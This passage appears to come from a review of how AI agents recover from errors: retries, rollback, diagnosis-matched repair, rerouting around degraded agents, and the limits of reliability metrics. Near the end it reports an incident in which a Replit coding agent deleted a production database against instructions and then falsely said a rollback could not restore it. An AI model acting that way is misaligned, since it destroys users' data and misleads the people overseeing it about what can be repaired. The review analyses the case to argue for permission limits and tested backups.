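| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the breaches were | Newer models broke fewer rules; the commonest breach was a wrong charge or refund |

Fault robustness is the metric closest to recovery:

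fault robustness = accuracy with injected faults / normal accuracy, capped at 1

An agent scores 0.9 if its accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when its tools sometimes fail. The high scores are only weak evidence that agents recover well from tool faults, because the testing software appears to have fixed most faults before they reached the agent. It selected 20% of tool calls for a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried each of these calls up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%, so only about 2% of all tool calls would have returned a fault to the agent.

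Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability lags behind accuracy. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on the τ-bench and GAIA benchmarks, while the reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Part of this lag comes from how the researchers built the score. Two of its three robustness metrics were already near their maximum, so they had little room to rise. Safety did improve, but the researchers left it out of the score because averaging could hide rare but serious harm. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but users can't change it on reasoning models, so random sampling may have lowered the consistency of several newer models.

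The separate metrics more firmly support the narrower claim that more capable models still often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. On GAIA, these models have become better at estimating their overall success rate but not at identifying which tasks they will fail. A developer who wants to run an agent unattended therefore can't rely on its accuracy score or its confidence to find the runs that need checking.

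### Retries and rollback

The simplest way for an agent to recover is to retry the failed step. This works well for faults that pass on their own, such as a brief network failure. If a call fails at random 20% of the time, four attempts in a row will all fail only 0.16% of the time. Retrying doesn't help if the agent has misspelled the name of a database field, because the same call will fail every time.

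Retrying a whole task helps only when an agent's results vary between attempts and a check can recognise success. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, three independent attempts raise the success rate to 94%. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and fails on the rest gains nothing from retrying, though it is easier to trust on a single attempt.

Starting again after an error wastes any good work done before it. A rollback instead returns the agent to a checkpoint, a copy of its state (such as its conversation and files) saved before the error. Suppose the system saves a checkpoint every ten steps, the agent makes an error at step 34, and a check detects it at step 47. The newest checkpoint, from step 40, already contains the error, so the system must return to step 30, which it can do only if it has kept that older checkpoint.

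Dubey tested rollback on 55 runs that had ended with a wrong answer. After each failure, the system returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue, with or without extra help. Each figure is an average over three repeats.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| An instruction to use its calculator | 28% |
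| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The check's finding, including figures | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without figures | 45% |

A fresh attempt alone repaired 16% of the failures, so most were not just bad luck. Naming the failed check was the only help that clearly beat this baseline after Dubey corrected for multiple comparisons. Giving the agent more information didn't seem to help it more. The findings with figures included the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases, but the agent did no better with them.

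Telling the agent which check had failed raised the success rate across all 120 runs from 52% to 73% and took about one extra model call per run. Unlike a model told to revise every answer, the system did not make any correct answers wrong, because the checks had flagged no correct runs.

Rollback helped less with faults outside the agent. In 25 runs with injected faults, retrying reliably repaired only changes of goal, in four out of five cases. When a tool was broken, the agent got the same bad result again. A loop detector still saved time when the agent was repeating itself, by stopping those runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

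### Matching the repair to the cause

A system that can diagnose the fault can choose something better than a retry. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, built a controller that links types of failure to repairs, much as the third network of the metacognitive loop was meant to do:

- After a timeout, it waits and retries, or switches to an equivalent tool.
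- If a tool rejects the agent's request as badly formed, it corrects the request.
- If retrieved information is out of date, it retrieves it again.
- If two sources disagree, it consults a third.
- If the agent is repeating itself, it stops the loop and replans from a stable checkpoint.

The controller tries local repairs first and has a limited number of attempts. It then verifies the result and treats a failed verification as a new fault to diagnose.

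Babu and Agrawal compared it with retrying and with replanning the whole task, using 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools. The table shows success rates when all three methods had the same number of repair attempts.

| Repair attempts allowed | Retry only | Replan everything | Matched repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 94.3% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100% |

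Diagnosis helped most when the agent had few attempts. With five attempts, even blind retrying almost always worked, because the simulated faults often disappeared on another try. In a separate test, removing the diagnosis from the controller lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%.

Verification helped when faults gave no error message. When tools sometimes returned wrong but plausible results, the methods without verification passed on a wrong answer in 13% to 18% of runs, while the controller with verification did so in none.

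These results show that the mechanism can work, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work in ordinary use. Babu and Agrawal chose both the faults and the repairs, so every fault had a suitable remedy. In a smaller test, a live language model used the tools, and retrying, replanning and matched repair all completed every task. A harder test would include faults that the controller's developers hadn't listed.

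### Rerouting around a degraded agent

In a system with several agents, another agent can take over when one fails. This is straightforward when the failing agent stops responding, but harder when it keeps replying in the correct format while its answers get worse, which engineers call a gray failure. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having neighbouring agents review each other's work.

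A neighbouring agent with the relevant skills scores each contribution three times, and the system takes the median. If the score is low or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers discuss the contribution and replace it if necessary before anyone uses it. The system also tracks each agent's scores over many tasks. If an agent's scores stay low, the system first sends all its work to two reviewers and later stops giving it ordinary tasks.

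An excluded agent produces no new work, so its scores would never improve even after the fault was gone. The system therefore sends it occasional test tasks and returns it to normal use if it does well on them. Any system that switches away from a faulty component needs a way to find out when the component works again.

In tests with some agents degraded, MeshHeal answered 83.9% of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge questions correctly, compared with 80.7% for the best alternative. It also used less than half as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Chen and colleagues created the gray failures by replacing an agent's model with a weaker one, so the reviewers still had strong models. That might not be true if all the agents shared a faulty model.

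### Actions that an agent can't undo

These repairs mostly assume that trying again does no harm. If a payment request times out, the payment may have gone through anyway, and a retry could pay the bill twice. A common protection is to give each payment a unique reference so that the bank ignores repeats. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that it has the same effect however many times the agent sends it. Rolling back the agent's conversation doesn't recall an email it has sent or restore a file it has deleted. For such actions, Babu and Agrawal recommend more cautious recovery, with stronger verification and possibly a person's approval.

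In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, which holds an application's live data, despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as an example of unreliability. The user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, wrote at the time that the agent had told him a rollback could not restore the database, but he tried one and it worked.

The agent's false statement could have made the damage permanent if Lemkin had believed it. Agents can also make the opposite mistake of treating a permanent deletion as reversible, which gives them less reason to avoid it. Whether data can be restored depends on which copies exist and whether they work. The people running the system can check this in advance by restoring a copy, without relying on what the agent says.

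The incident also shows that an agent can break a rule that exists only in its instructions. The agent had been told not to delete the database but was still able to. A database account without permission to delete would have stopped it, whatever the model's output. If an agent sometimes needs to delete data, separate software could require a recent, tested backup first. Like the Simplex architecture, this software would check that recovery is possible before allowing the command. Even then, restoring the backup would lose any data written since it was made.

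Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have identified this weakness before release, by measuring how severe the agent's failures were and whether it obeyed the rule when the instructions were reworded. This is plausible, but they didn't test the Replit agent. Their combined safety score could also hide such a risk. It is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

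where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent that makes a minor mistake on four tasks in 100 scores 0.99, and so does one that destroys a database on one task in 100. A developer therefore needs to look at the severity of violations separately.

Irreversible errors also limit what repair can achieve. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps, one error in 20 is irreversible and makes the task fail, and the agent repairs all the others. Its chance of success is then 95% over 100 steps and 61% over 1,000. Better repair can't raise either figure, so further improvement has to come from preventing the irreversible errors.
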